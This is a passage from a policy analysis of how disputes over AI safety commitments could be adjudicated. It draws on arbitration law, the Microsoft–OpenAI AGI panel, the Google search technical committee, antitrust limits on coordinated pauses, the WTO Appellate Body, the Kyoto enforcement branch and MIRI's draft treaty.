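Section 5 gives a developer no right to appeal a finding. The developer can dispute the finding in its 14-day reply or ask the Under Secretary to order a second assessment, but the Under Secretary may decline. A short appeal to an independent technical panel would be fairer, especially if the government later makes the corrections compulsory.

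The public has even fewer options. If a state attorney general who has opted in to receive the reports challenges a redaction as excessive, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days, and an improper redaction can cost the developer up to $1 million a day. Ordinary citizens cannot request that review. They can report a safety incident to the Under Secretary after it occurs, but the Under Secretary does not have to read their report.

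## Arbitrators, expert panels and court-appointed committees

A verifier can report that a model is dangerous, but someone has to decide who is right if the developer disagrees. Companies with a contract dispute often go to arbitrators, private judges whose decisions the courts enforce. Rival developers could also use arbitration to enforce promises about safety.

### How arbitration binds

Arbitration depends on consent. Two companies agree in their contract to send any dispute under it to arbitrators, and a company that has not agreed to this normally cannot be brought before them. The contract can also set the procedure and the method for choosing the arbitrators. Commonly, each side names one and those two pick a chair. The parties can require expertise, so three machine-learning researchers could decide a dispute about a model.

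A company that has signed an arbitration agreement cannot easily back out. Under the US Federal Arbitration Act of 1925, a court can order the company to arbitrate and can appoint an arbitrator if it refuses to name one. The arbitrators' decision, called an award, is final. Once a court confirms the award, it has the force of a judgment, and a company that disobeys an order in it risks punishment for contempt.

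The Federal Arbitration Act allows courts to cancel an award for fraud or corruption, evident bias, serious procedural misconduct such as refusing to hear important evidence, or because the arbitrators exceeded the powers the parties gave them. A court cannot cancel an award just because the arbitrators misread the evidence or the law. The Supreme Court held in *Hall Street v. Mattel* (2008) that companies cannot add to these grounds by contract. Judges therefore check an arbitrator's reasoning much less closely than they usually check a government agency's.

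The New York Convention of 1958 makes arbitration awards enforceable in more than 170 countries. A court may refuse to enforce a foreign award if, for example, the agreement to arbitrate was invalid, the loser had no proper chance to present its case, or the arbitrators decided something outside the agreement. It may also refuse if its own law does not let arbitrators decide that kind of dispute, or if enforcement would violate the country's public policy.

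### A private quarrel and a public rule

Arbitrators usually hear cases in private, and their awards often stay unpublished and do not bind later arbitrators. This suits a developer and a data-centre company arguing over late delivery, because they keep their secrets, they may want to work together again, and a bad award hurts only the two companies that chose the arbitrators.

A safety rule protects people who had no say in choosing the arbitrators. Suppose arbitrators decide that a model gives "material" help with cyberattacks only if it does much better than existing tools. Other developers with the same word in their agreements never learn of the decision, and another tribunal can decide the opposite a month later. Private arbitrators can apply a vague standard for decades without making it clearer, whereas courts that publish their reasons gradually clarify it.

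The parties can also settle. If a developer breaks a promise to withhold a dangerous model, its rival may accept $100 million to drop the claim. Such a settlement is a sensible way to end a commercial dispute, but it leaves the model on the market.

Arbitration need not be secret, however. The Court of Arbitration for Sport publishes many of its doping decisions, and its panels generally follow earlier ones, so athletes can learn what the rules mean. AI developers could agree to arbitration that works the same way.

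### The panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a private arbiter to decide one question, whether OpenAI had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The companies needed a way to decide this because, since 2019, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology had depended on OpenAI not having achieved AGI.

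OpenAI and Microsoft's contract once used profit as a proxy for AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a press report that AGI would count as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors. An accountant could apply that test more easily than a computer scientist could apply the definition in OpenAI's charter. But a very profitable chatbot might pass the test while a far more capable system that nobody had yet sold might fail it.

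OpenAI (2025) announced in a joint statement with Microsoft on 28 October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would continue its revenue-share payments to Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032 whatever the panel decided.

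OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI early, and the panel was a sensible check on that. But if OpenAI had built AGI and delayed declaring it, or never declared it, the published terms gave nobody a way to bring the question to the panel.

The companies published almost nothing else. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* noted that they had not said who would sit on the panel, what criteria it would use or what AGI meant. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's, made clear in a joint podcast that they did not share a definition. Experts need a definition to verify a declaration, so either the contract contained one that the public could not see, or the panel would have had to write its own.

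The arrangement appears to have lasted six months. In February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended deal under which its payments run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel. Willison infers from this wording that the clause is gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports the same. OpenAI had not publicly declared AGI, so the panel had nothing to verify.

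Microsoft and OpenAI replaced a vague standard with a date, which made their finances easier to plan. Developers could not do the same with a safety promise, because no one can know in advance the date when a model will become dangerous. They could, however, abolish their arbiter as Microsoft and OpenAI did, because two companies that create a private arbiter can end it whenever both find it inconvenient.

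### The Google search committee

A court can create an expert body that the company under scrutiny cannot abolish. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in internet search and search advertising. The court's *Final Judgment* (2025) orders Google to share search data and results with approved competitors, which can include makers of AI chatbots. It also creates a five-member technical committee to monitor Google's compliance.

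The federal government, a group of states and Google each select one member of the committee, and a majority of those three select the other two. The judge appoints all five, and the parties may object to a candidate only for failing the published requirements on expertise and conflicts of interest. Google therefore has some influence over the committee but does not control it. Any party can ask the judge to remove a member who fails to act diligently and in line with the judgment's purposes.

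On reasonable notice, the committee may interview any Google employee, copy any document, enter premises and examine the company's systems. It may also study the source code and algorithms under a confidentiality agreement. Google cannot withdraw this access, whereas the evaluators OpenAI invited had to negotiate for similar access.

The committee has much less power over what happens next. It investigates complaints, proposes remedies and advises on matters such as how often Google must share data. If it suspects a violation, it must tell the governments that sued, and they decide whether to go back to the judge. Google can object in court to any recommendation about what the judgment means or requires. According to Courthouse News, Mehta has called the committee an "instrument" to help the Justice Department enforce the remedies. It is therefore closer to an expert investigator than to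 an arbitrator.

Only the court can interpret the judgment with binding effect, change it or punish Google for violating it. The order runs for six years, but delaying compliance until it expires would be risky for Google. For four years afterwards, the governments can sue over earlier violations and ask the court to make Google comply for at least another four years.

Google pays the committee's costs, and the judgment makes it hard for the company to pressure the committee by withholding money. If Google objects to a bill, it must do so within ten days, prove that the amount is unreasonable and put the disputed sum in escrow. The committee normally recovers its costs of defending the bill even if it loses. The judgment did not fix the members' salaries, however. PYMNTS reported that the government wanted full-time members paid about as much as senior Silicon Valley executives, while Google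 wanted part-time members paid more like expert witnesses.

The judge appointed the first three members of the committee overseeing the Google search remedies on 21 January 2026, according to MLex's *US judge signs off on committee overseeing Google search monopolization remedies* (2026). They could not start until they had negotiated and signed agreements on their services, confidentiality and indemnity, which took until 30 March. They then chose the last two members, a Yale professor and a technology executive, and the judge approved both, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

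Access to the source code needed another agreement, for which the judgment set no deadline. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs’ First Status Report on Google’s Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), Google sent its first draft on 14 April, 130 days after the judgment. The report also says that an emailed inquiry of 2 April about security standards was still unanswered a month later. But when the members used their power under the judgment to demand licensing documents on 27 April, Google began delivering them within four days. One comparison from Google's opponents proves little, but it suggests that the right to demand evidence matters.

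Mehta had expected the setup to take a year. Koenig (2026), in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, reported that by the end of October he was worried that preparations were taking too long. The committee has since given him technical advice that he would have struggled to get from the parties. Koenig (2026), in *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, reports the committee's view that Google can share search results with AI companies while blocking their use for "grounding", in which a chatbot bases its answers on retrieved material.

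Outsiders will learn less, because the members may make no public statements and their reports are confidential unless the court allows disclosure. Rivals and users can complain to the committee, but the judgment gives them no other rights and sets no deadline for the committee to finish an investigation. Arnao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust*, recommend presuming that any dispute lasting more than 30 days is a problem, and taking it to the judge if Google caused the delay. They also point to the committee that oversaw Microsoft after its antitrust case two decades ago. That committee had an office on Microsoft's premises and turned broad phrases in the court's order into measurable benchmarks.

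A similar committee could oversee a frontier developer's safety promises, for example as part of a settlement of California's lawsuit against OpenAI. Google's overseers may not work for Google or its competitors for a year after they leave, and the parties' proposed list of competitors includes Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (U.S. Department of Justice, *Joint Status Report*, 2026). Staffing the new committee under the same rule would be difficult, because an AI specialist would have to give up most of the best-paid jobs in the field for a year. Google's committee also depends on the case against the company surviving appeal. Both sides have appealed and asked for a hearing as early as 9 December, according to Koenig (2026), in *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

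### What rival developers may agree

Developers could make their own agreement without waiting for a lawsuit, but Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint pause risks being illegal per se, but courts judge most agreements under the more lenient "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms.

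Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies antitrust law to the versions of *Coordinated Pausing*, an early scheme for joint pauses. A developer that stops on its own, without any understanding with its rivals, has made no agreement and faces little risk. Developers that sign a contract to stop together face considerable risk. If a law requires them all to stop, they can obey it without violating antitrust law.

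In the version with a shared auditor, each developer signs a separate contract with the auditor instead of with its rivals. Felstead thinks a court might still treat this as a joint limit on output, although independent, objective tests would help the developers argue for the rule of reason. *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939) supports this caution. A cinema chain's manager sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose restrictions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court found a conspiracy without direct evidence that the distributors had talked to one another, because each had imposed restrictions knowing that the others had been asked to do the same.

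A neutral third party can do useful work without telling one developer to stop because of another's model. It could probably run the same tests on every developer's models, give each company its own results, publish the methods and warn the government of serious dangers. Each developer would then decide alone whether to pause. The tester should not share prices or release dates, which rivals could use to coordinate. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act helps with joint testing by putting joint research contracts under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, rather than triple that amount. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so it may not cover a pause.

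Developers could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which says whether the department intends to sue over a plan. The department can change its mind, and the letter does not stop states or private plaintiffs from suing. Congress could give firmer protection. The Law Reform Institute has drafted an exemption, which Felstead supports, for sharing "information or assistance" to reduce frontier AI risks. The exemption clearly covers test results, but a promise to stop training is hard to describe as information or assistance. Felstead's other suggestion, that Congress amend the research act, fits a pause better. The amendment would permit pauses that respond to a specific danger, under a transparent process with a time limit and review.

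### A pause contract in dispute

Suppose Congress has passed such an amendment. Developers A and B agree that both will stop training and releasing frontier models for 90 days if either has a model that can break into a corporate network without human help. In March, A hears that B's new model can do this, but B denies it. The contract would need to have settled six things beforehand.

| Term | What to fix | How B can stall without it |
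|---|---|---|
| Test | The tasks, the pass mark and the version of the model | Argue over what the capability means |
| Evidence | Who may run the model, and what follows if B refuses access | Say that the model is too secret to share |
| Deadline | Arbitrators named in advance, and a date for their ruling | Take weeks to name an arbitrator, then object to A's |
| Interim measures | Whether both developers stop while they wait | Finish training before the ruling |
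| Remedy | When the pause starts, and the price of ignoring it | Let the 90 days run out |
| Publication | What the arbitrators announce, and when | Keep customers and officials from finding out |

The test can fail to settle a dispute if the contract doesn't specify which version of the model to test. Suppose the contract uses 20 simulated networks and sets the pass mark at 10. B's model takes over 14 of them before B adds safeguards, but only 2 afterwards, because it now refuses most of the tasks. If the contract mentions only "B's model", each side can reasonably argue that the result in its favor should count. Testing the version without safeguards is safer, since a jailbreak could bypass them or a thief could remove them.

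Only B can supply the model, so the contract should give a named tester access to it within days. Both companies should sign the confidentiality agreement in advance, which did not happen with Google's source code. If B refuses access, the arbitrators should presume that the model has the capability, because otherwise B would do better to hide a bad result than to disclose it.

A poorly worded remedy could let B avoid the pause even if it loses the case. If the 90 days run from the day the capability appeared, say 1 March, they end on 30 May. Arbitrators who rule for A on 15 June would be ordering a pause that is already over. Even fast arbitration can take longer than 90 days. The expedited rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, a leading arbitration institution, allow six months from the first case-management conference. The 90 days should therefore start on the day B actually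 stops.

The same institution's emergency arbitrators normally rule within 15 days, and they could order both developers to stop while the main case continues. This creates the opposite danger, a false alarm. If a pause costs B $50 million a week and A $10 million, a six-week dispute costs B $300 million and A $60 million. A developer that is far behind might accept a $60 million loss to delay the leader. The contract could require A to deposit money that goes to B only if the claim had no reasonable basis, since taking the deposit after every failed claim would also discourage honest warnings.

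B might also ignore the award and pay damages. These compensate A only for its own losses, which may be small, because most of the harm from a dangerous model falls on other people. The contract cannot set an enormous fine instead, since American courts generally refuse to enforce a penalty far above the loss the parties could reasonably expect. A court-confirmed order to stop is stronger than damages. The developers could also have their cloud providers sign the contract and promise to suspend computing power when the arbitrators order it. Arbitrators have no power over a provider that has not agreed.

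Without an amendment from Congress, B could stall even more effectively by arguing that the pause agreement had always been an illegal restraint of trade. Arbitrators may decide antitrust questions, but the Supreme Court indicated in *Mitsubishi v. Soler* (1985) that American courts can review the matter again before enforcing the award. B could therefore benefit from the agreement when A's model triggered a pause, then challenge it when its own model did.

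### People outside the contract

Suppose the arbitrators wrongly clear B's model, and criminals use it to break into a hospital. The hospital could not have started the arbitration, given evidence or asked a court to cancel the award, because it had not signed the arbitration agreement. A contract can give outsiders enforceable rights, but only if the parties intend it to, and developers have an obvious reason to say they don't. The award would not bind the hospital, so it could still sue B for negligence, but only after the harm had happened. If the award was private, the hospital might not know that anyone had warned of the danger.

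Almost no outsiders have a legal way to enforce a pause, but some customers who want the model can challenge one in court. If developers A and B pause without an antitrust exemption, a business that pays more as a result can sue both for triple damages.

A government agency could sign the contract as a third party, with the right to start a case, see the evidence and veto any settlement or amendment. A and B could then no longer cancel their promises in private, but they might decide not to sign an agreement that includes a regulator.

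## Two older arbiters: the WTO Appellate Body and the Kyoto enforcement branch

Governments have set up a number of arbiters over themselves, with rules published in advance. Two of them had especially detailed procedures and penalties. The Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) heard appeals in trade disputes from the mid-1990s until 2019, when the United States left it with too few members to sit. The enforcement branch of the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, judged whether industrialised countries had kept their promises to limit and report their greenhouse gas emissions. Canada withdrew from the treaty before the branch could judge its emissions.

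### How a WTO ruling takes effect

WTO members promise to limit their tariffs and subsidies and not to discriminate against foreign goods. Suppose country A puts an illegal tariff on steel from country B. Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, B must first try to negotiate, normally for 60 days. It can then ask for a panel, usually of three trade experts, none of them from A or B unless both agree. The panel shows both sides a draft so they can point out mistakes, then sends its final report to a committee of all WTO members.

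Hart and Murrill (2021) recount in *The World Trade Organization’s (WTO’s) Appellate Body* that before 1995 a country could block a ruling against itself. The WTO's founders reversed this rule. The committee must now adopt a report unless its members agree by consensus to reject it, and the winner is unlikely to join that consensus. A country can delay the creation of a panel only once. On 24 November 2026 the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again at the next meeting, an American objection will not be enough to stop the panel.

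Either side could appeal on points of law to the Appellate Body, three of whose seven members heard each case. They normally had 60 days to decide and never more than 90. The committee adopted their reports almost automatically too.

The WTO cannot fine a country or strike down its laws. A country that loses a case gets a reasonable period to comply, with 15 months as the guideline. If it fails to comply, the winner can get permission to retaliate in proportion, usually by raising its own tariffs. If country A's tariff costs country B $200 million in exports a year, B may cut A's exports by about the same amount. B normally gets nothing for the trade it lost earlier. A case with an appeal is meant to take up to 12 months, so with the 15 months to comply, A could keep its tariff for more than two years without penalty.

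The threat of retaliation has worked when the side that won the case was large. In November 2003 the Appellate Body ruled against American steel tariffs, and the European Union prepared to retaliate against $2.2 billion of American goods. President George W. Bush lifted the tariffs within a month. Antigua and Barbuda, which has about 100,000 people, won a case over American restrictions on online gambling and got the right to retaliate by $21 million a year, but a decade later it had still not done so.

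### What the United States objected to

The United States has brought more WTO cases than any other member. It complained about the Appellate Body for years, under presidents of both parties, before acting.

The simplest US complaint concerned the 90-day limit on appeals. According to the US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020), the Appellate Body decided 87 of its first 101 appeals in time and got the parties' consent to be late in the other 14. In 2011 it took 104 days to decide a dispute about Chinese tyres, without asking either side for consent. The United States objected, even though it had won the case. Longer delays followed, which the Appellate Body blamed on complicated cases and a shortage of staff. Those would have been good reasons to renegotiate the limit, but the United States was right to object, because under the treaty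 appeals may "in no case" take longer than 90 days.

The treaty set no consequence for a late ruling. In 2019 the United States argued that a report issued after 90 days was not legally an Appellate Body report, so the committee need not adopt it automatically. Under the FRONTIER Act, a Commerce Secretary who missed a deadline would similarly lose the order, which makes sense because the Secretary wants it. But cancelling a late appeal ruling would punish the country that had won, while the judges responsible for the delay would lose nothing.

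The second complaint was about precedent. In 2008 the Appellate Body said that panels should follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. The treaty reserves authoritative interpretations for the members, so the United States accused the judges of making law for countries that had never agreed to it. Defenders replied that the treaty also aims to give governments "security and predictability", which they cannot have if similar cases end differently. Hart and Murrill add that the phrase "cogent reasons" may only describe how international tribunals normally treat past rulings, which is as persuasive.

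Any arbiter over AI developers that publishes its reasons will face this conflict. Developers will want it to follow its past decisions, and as it does, more of the rules will come from the arbiter and fewer from those who wrote its mandate. Giving the mandate's writers a workable way to overrule the arbiter's interpretations would ease the problem.

The third complaint, that the judges went beyond the treaty's text, mattered most to American industry. One example concerns "zeroing", a way of calculating dumping. A company dumps goods when it sells them abroad for less than at home, and the importing country may then charge a duty to offset the difference. Suppose a company charges $100 at home and sells one item in the United States for $90 and another for $110. On average, it has not dumped. An official who uses zeroing counts the $10 shortfall on the first item but treats the $10 excess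 on the second as zero. That gives $10 of dumping on $200 of sales, and a duty of 5%.

The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against zeroing. The United States answered that the anti-dumping agreement never mentions the practice and allows for more than one permissible reading of a provision. Defenders of the rulings could reply that the agreement also requires a "fair comparison" of prices, and that ignoring the high ones is hard to call fair. The American argument still has some force, since the clause about permissible readings achieves little if the judges always find that only one reading is permissible. Former members of the Appellate Body wrote in 2016 that a government's disagreement with a ruling does not prove that the judges exceeded their mandate. That is true, but the treaty gave nobody else the power to decide whether the judges had exceeded it.

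### A veto over appointments

The WTO's founders ended the losing country's power to veto a ruling, but any member country could still block the appointment of a judge, because appointments to the Appellate Body required consensus. Judges served for four years and could serve one more term, which also required consensus.

The Obama administration used this power selectively. In 2011 it declined to support a second term for Jennifer Hillman, whom the United States had itself nominated. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of Seung Wha Chang, citing "abstract discussions" in his opinions, which gave the remaining members reason to think they could lose their posts over their rulings. Others eventually filled both seats, but the first Trump administration then blocked every appointment as terms expired. An appeal must be heard by three of the body's seven members. When two more terms ended on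 10 December 2019, only one member remained, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020).

Besides leaving appeals unheard, the empty Appellate Body lets a losing country block a ruling indefinitely. The country only has to appeal, because the committee may not adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". The WTO's head of legal affairs had counted 25 by September 2026, including four in the previous year, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026).

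The United States has itself appealed a ruling to the non-functioning Appellate Body. On 30 January 2026, a panel found that tax credits in the US Inflation Reduction Act, which gave a bonus for using American-made content, broke WTO rules (Naidu (2026), *Into the Void*). Kanth (2026), *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reported the American appeal the following month, along with the 95th American refusal to start filling the body's vacancies.

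Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's director-general, calls it a myth that the system no longer functions. The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026) cites 55 new cases since the paralysis began, or about eight a year. The WTO numbers its cases in order and had reached number 591 by November 2019, an average of about 24 a year. Several things could explain the drop, but a government has less reason to sue if it expects the loser to appeal to a body that can no longer hear the case. Some countries still accept rulings. In March 2026 the director-general said members had let five panel reports stand without appeal in the previous two years and had settled eight other disputes.

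By late November, 132 members had asked 102 times for new appointments to the Appellate Body. The United States refused again and said it had identified 56 examples of the Body creating new rights or obligations. Members have discussed making panel reports final. This would stop losing parties from blocking rulings by appealing to a body that can't hear them, but it would leave nobody to correct a panel's legal errors. A General Council meeting in October produced no decisions on reform (McLoone (2026), in *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*).

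### A substitute for countries that want one

In 2020 the European Union and other members set up their own replacement, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). It relies on a clause that lets WTO members settle a dispute by arbitration if both sides agree. Countries that join the MPIA agree to this before they know who will win any case. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. Their award binds both sides without a vote of the committee, so no other country can block it, and the usual rules on retaliation apply.

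Arbitrators under the MPIA had decided two appeals by March 2026, both within 90 days. The first, in December 2022, was about Colombia's duties on frozen fries from Europe. The second, in July 2025, was between the European Union and China, over Chinese court orders that kept European companies from defending their patents in other countries.

Cambodia's entry in September 2026 brought the MPIA to 62 members with 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*. The United States has stayed out. In the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, Okonjo-Iweala argues that the MPIA's real success is its members' promise not to appeal into the void against one another. That promise has value, but the countries that made it were probably the readiest to accept rulings anyway. A voluntary arbitration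 scheme for AI developers would have the same weakness, because careless developers could stay out.

### Kyoto's published penalties

The Kyoto Protocol gave each participating industrialised country a limit on its total emissions for 2008–2012. A country that expected to exceed its limit could buy spare allowances from another.

Under the procedures of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), the parties to the Kyoto Protocol elected a compliance committee of twenty people, ten in an advisory branch and ten in the enforcement branch. The enforcement branch had one member from each of the five UN regions, one from the small island states, two more from industrialised countries and two more from developing ones. Its members needed legal experience and served as individuals. If they could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrialised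 countries and a majority of the rest, so no single government had a veto.

Most cases began when expert reviewers found a problem in a country's reports. The published deadlines for an ordinary case added up to 35 weeks.

| Step | Longest time allowed |
|---|---|
| The branch decides whether to take the case | 3 weeks |
| The country replies in writing | 10 weeks |
| The branch holds a hearing, if the country wants one | 4 weeks |
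| The branch makes a preliminary finding | 4 weeks |
| The country replies again | 10 weeks |
| The branch makes its final decision | 4 weeks |

The country had 20 of the 35 weeks for its replies, though cases about access to emissions trading had shorter deadlines. The European Commission, by comparison, may give an AI provider as little as three weeks to answer its preliminary findings.

The rules also set the penalties. A country that did not measure and report its emissions properly lost access to trading until it fixed the problem. A country that exceeded its limit had to write a plan for complying, lost the right to sell allowances, and had 1.3 times the excess deducted from its limit for the next period. If it emitted 10 million tonnes too much, its next limit would fall by 13 million tonnes. The extra 3 million worked like interest, at a rate of about 5.4% a year if the country made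 up each tonne five years later on average.

The enforcement branch had no discretion over the size of this penalty once it found an excess, but countries could offset or avoid the penalty because they negotiated their own limits for the next period. A country that expected a deduction could hold out for a looser limit or refuse to accept any. The legal basis was also weak, because the Protocol required an amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences, and the parties adopted this one by an ordinary decision.

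A country could appeal only against a decision about its emissions limit, and only by claiming that the branch had denied it due process. The country had 45 days to appeal to the annual meeting of all the parties, which could override the branch by a three-quarters vote and send the case back. A yearly meeting of governments is poorly suited to hearing appeals. Croatia, the only country to try, appealed in January 2010 and gave up in August 2011 without a ruling.

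### Greece's suspension and Canada's exit

Greece was the first country to lose access to trading. After it changed the institution responsible for measuring its emissions, reviewers found that it could no longer be relied on to measure them properly. The enforcement branch took up the case in January 2008, held a hearing in March and suspended Greece on 17 April. Greece rebuilt its system, and the branch restored its access on 13 November, 210 days later.

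Greece knew from the published rules what it had done wrong, what it would lose and how to get it back. The branch later suspended and reinstated several other countries, including Bulgaria, Romania and Ukraine. Some of the credit for the clear reinstatement procedures belongs to a bloc of industrialised countries outside the European Union, which "fought very hard" for them in 2001, according to Climate Action Network, a coalition of environmental groups. The coalition took this as a sign that those countries expected to be fully bound.

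Canada belonged to that bloc. Its limit was 6% below its 1990 emissions, but by 2009 it was emitting about 17% more than in 1990. If it stayed at that level for all five years, its excess would total 115% of its 1990 emissions, and the deduction would be about 150%. On 12 December 2011 the government announced that Canada would withdraw. Its environment minister put the cost of complying at C$14 billion, mostly for buying allowances abroad.

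The Protocol let any country leave with a year's notice, so Canada had left by 15 December 2012, about two weeks before the commitment period ended. The enforcement branch could not have ruled on Canada's emissions limit until countries had reported their final figures, roughly three years later. Daniel Turp, a Canadian law professor, argued in court that the government had acted illegally because Parliament had passed a statute to implement the Protocol, but the judge ruled against him.

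The 1.3 penalty probably did not drive Canada out, because Canada had already refused a limit for the next period, so there was nothing to deduct it from. Withdrawing did spare Canada from buying allowances and from being formally found to have broken its promise. The branch never had to apply the penalty, because every country that stayed met its limit, some by buying allowances. But many former communist countries had limits far above what they emitted after their industries collapsed, so the record is weak evidence of whether the penalty deterred anyone.

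### Where the comparison with AI developers fails

A company under national law cannot withdraw as Canada did from the Kyoto Protocol. When Commerce restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic disputed the reasons but switched the models off the same day. A developer can avoid European rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but it then gives up European customers. Moving its staff, data centres and chips out of the United States would be much harder. A single developer also cannot veto the appointment of the officials who oversee it, although it can lobby against them or their budget.

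The comparison fits private arrangements much better. OpenAI's outside evaluators depend on its invitation, and two developers that have agreed to arbitrate can jointly cancel the agreement. The comparison also fits any international body whose members are states, since a government might empty such a body to protect its own leading developer.

Drafters could make it harder for one government to block appointments by keeping judges in office until their successors take over, or by letting a large majority appoint them. The Kyoto committee's members were elected in roughly this way, and no country shut it down by refusing to fill a seat. But a government that cannot block appointments may decide not to join. The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998 and never ratified it, so the enforcement branch had no power over what was then the world's largest emitter.

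## A proposed treaty council with power over AI chips

One way to get powerful countries to join a treaty is to give them control of its arbiter. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, took this approach in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty published in November 2025. It would create a council, initially just the United States and China, with power over most of the world's AI chips and over disputes about their use. No government has adopted the draft, but it describes in unusual detail how control of chips and dispute settlement could work together.

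### What the agreement would forbid

The agreement would stop anyone from building superintelligence until people know how to do it safely, which could take decades. It defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test for that, so the agreement sets its practical limits in floating-point operations (FLOP), a measure of computation.

| Size of training run | Rule |
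|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors both approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

The draft prohibits further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. These limits are strict. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency power starts at 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times that limit.

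Monitoring would apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an owner of a smaller cluster could not easily break the main limit. Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters, register them and move them to declared sites. Owners could keep their chips and go on running existing models under supervision.

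Scher and colleagues prefer numbers partly because they leave less room for argument than words do. They cite a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. But their draft also restricts research that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence, and the officials who apply this standard may redraw its boundaries. Researchers could at least ask those officials beforehand whether a project is allowed, which matters because the researchers' own governments would have to punish violations.

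### A council of two

The Executive Council would start with the United States and China and could admit others. It would set policy, approve inspections and appoint the head of the Coalition Technical Body (CTB). The CTB would track chips, check how their owners use them and propose changes to the technical rules. Council decisions would need every member's agreement, and any member could veto a CTB decision. Either country could therefore leave the CTB without a head by blocking a new appointment when a term ends, much as the United States left the WTO's Appellate Body without members.

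The two countries can also veto ordinary research in other countries. Suppose a university in Kenya wants to train a Swahili language model with 10²³ FLOP. The American or Chinese inspector can refuse without giving a reason, and has no deadline for deciding. Kenya's government could complain, but only to the Council, where the country that refused can block any decision.

### How a complaint would proceed

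Article XI sets out the procedure for disputes:

1. Any member country may complain about another, including about its use of force under the agreement. It notifies the accused country, the head of the CTB and the Council.
2. The accused country must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days.
3. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining country may ask the Council to help adjudicate. It may also request a challenge inspection, which is a visit to a suspected site at short notice.
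4. The Council shares what it knows, and may ask the CTB to collect documents, hold closed technical sessions and recommend a solution.
5. If the Council finds a violation, it may require more monitoring, restrict the country's AI work, make it give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend that members take "protective actions", which can include military force.

Companies cannot start a case, even though they own most of the chips. Employees can report violations confidentially, and the draft protects them from retaliation, but a report does not oblige the Council to act.

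There are no deadlines after the second step, so the Council has no date by which it must rule, even though Scher and colleagues hope the process is fast enough that countries will wait for a ruling before using force. The article also sets no standard of proof and does not give the accused country a hearing or a right to see the evidence. The Council need not explain its decision, and no court or other body hears appeals.

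### Force before a ruling

Under Article XII, a member country may take protective actions without waiting for the Council. It needs "credible evidence" that someone, inside or outside the agreement, is trying or about to try to build superintelligence in violation of the rules. The permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and bombing data centres. They must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the country should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council.

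The country that wants to act decides for itself whether its evidence is credible and whether there is an emergency. Under the draft's definitions, any unauthorised AI development above the training limits is presumed to be aimed at superintelligence, which makes that country's case easier. The presumption would cover an unauthorised training run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less than the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.

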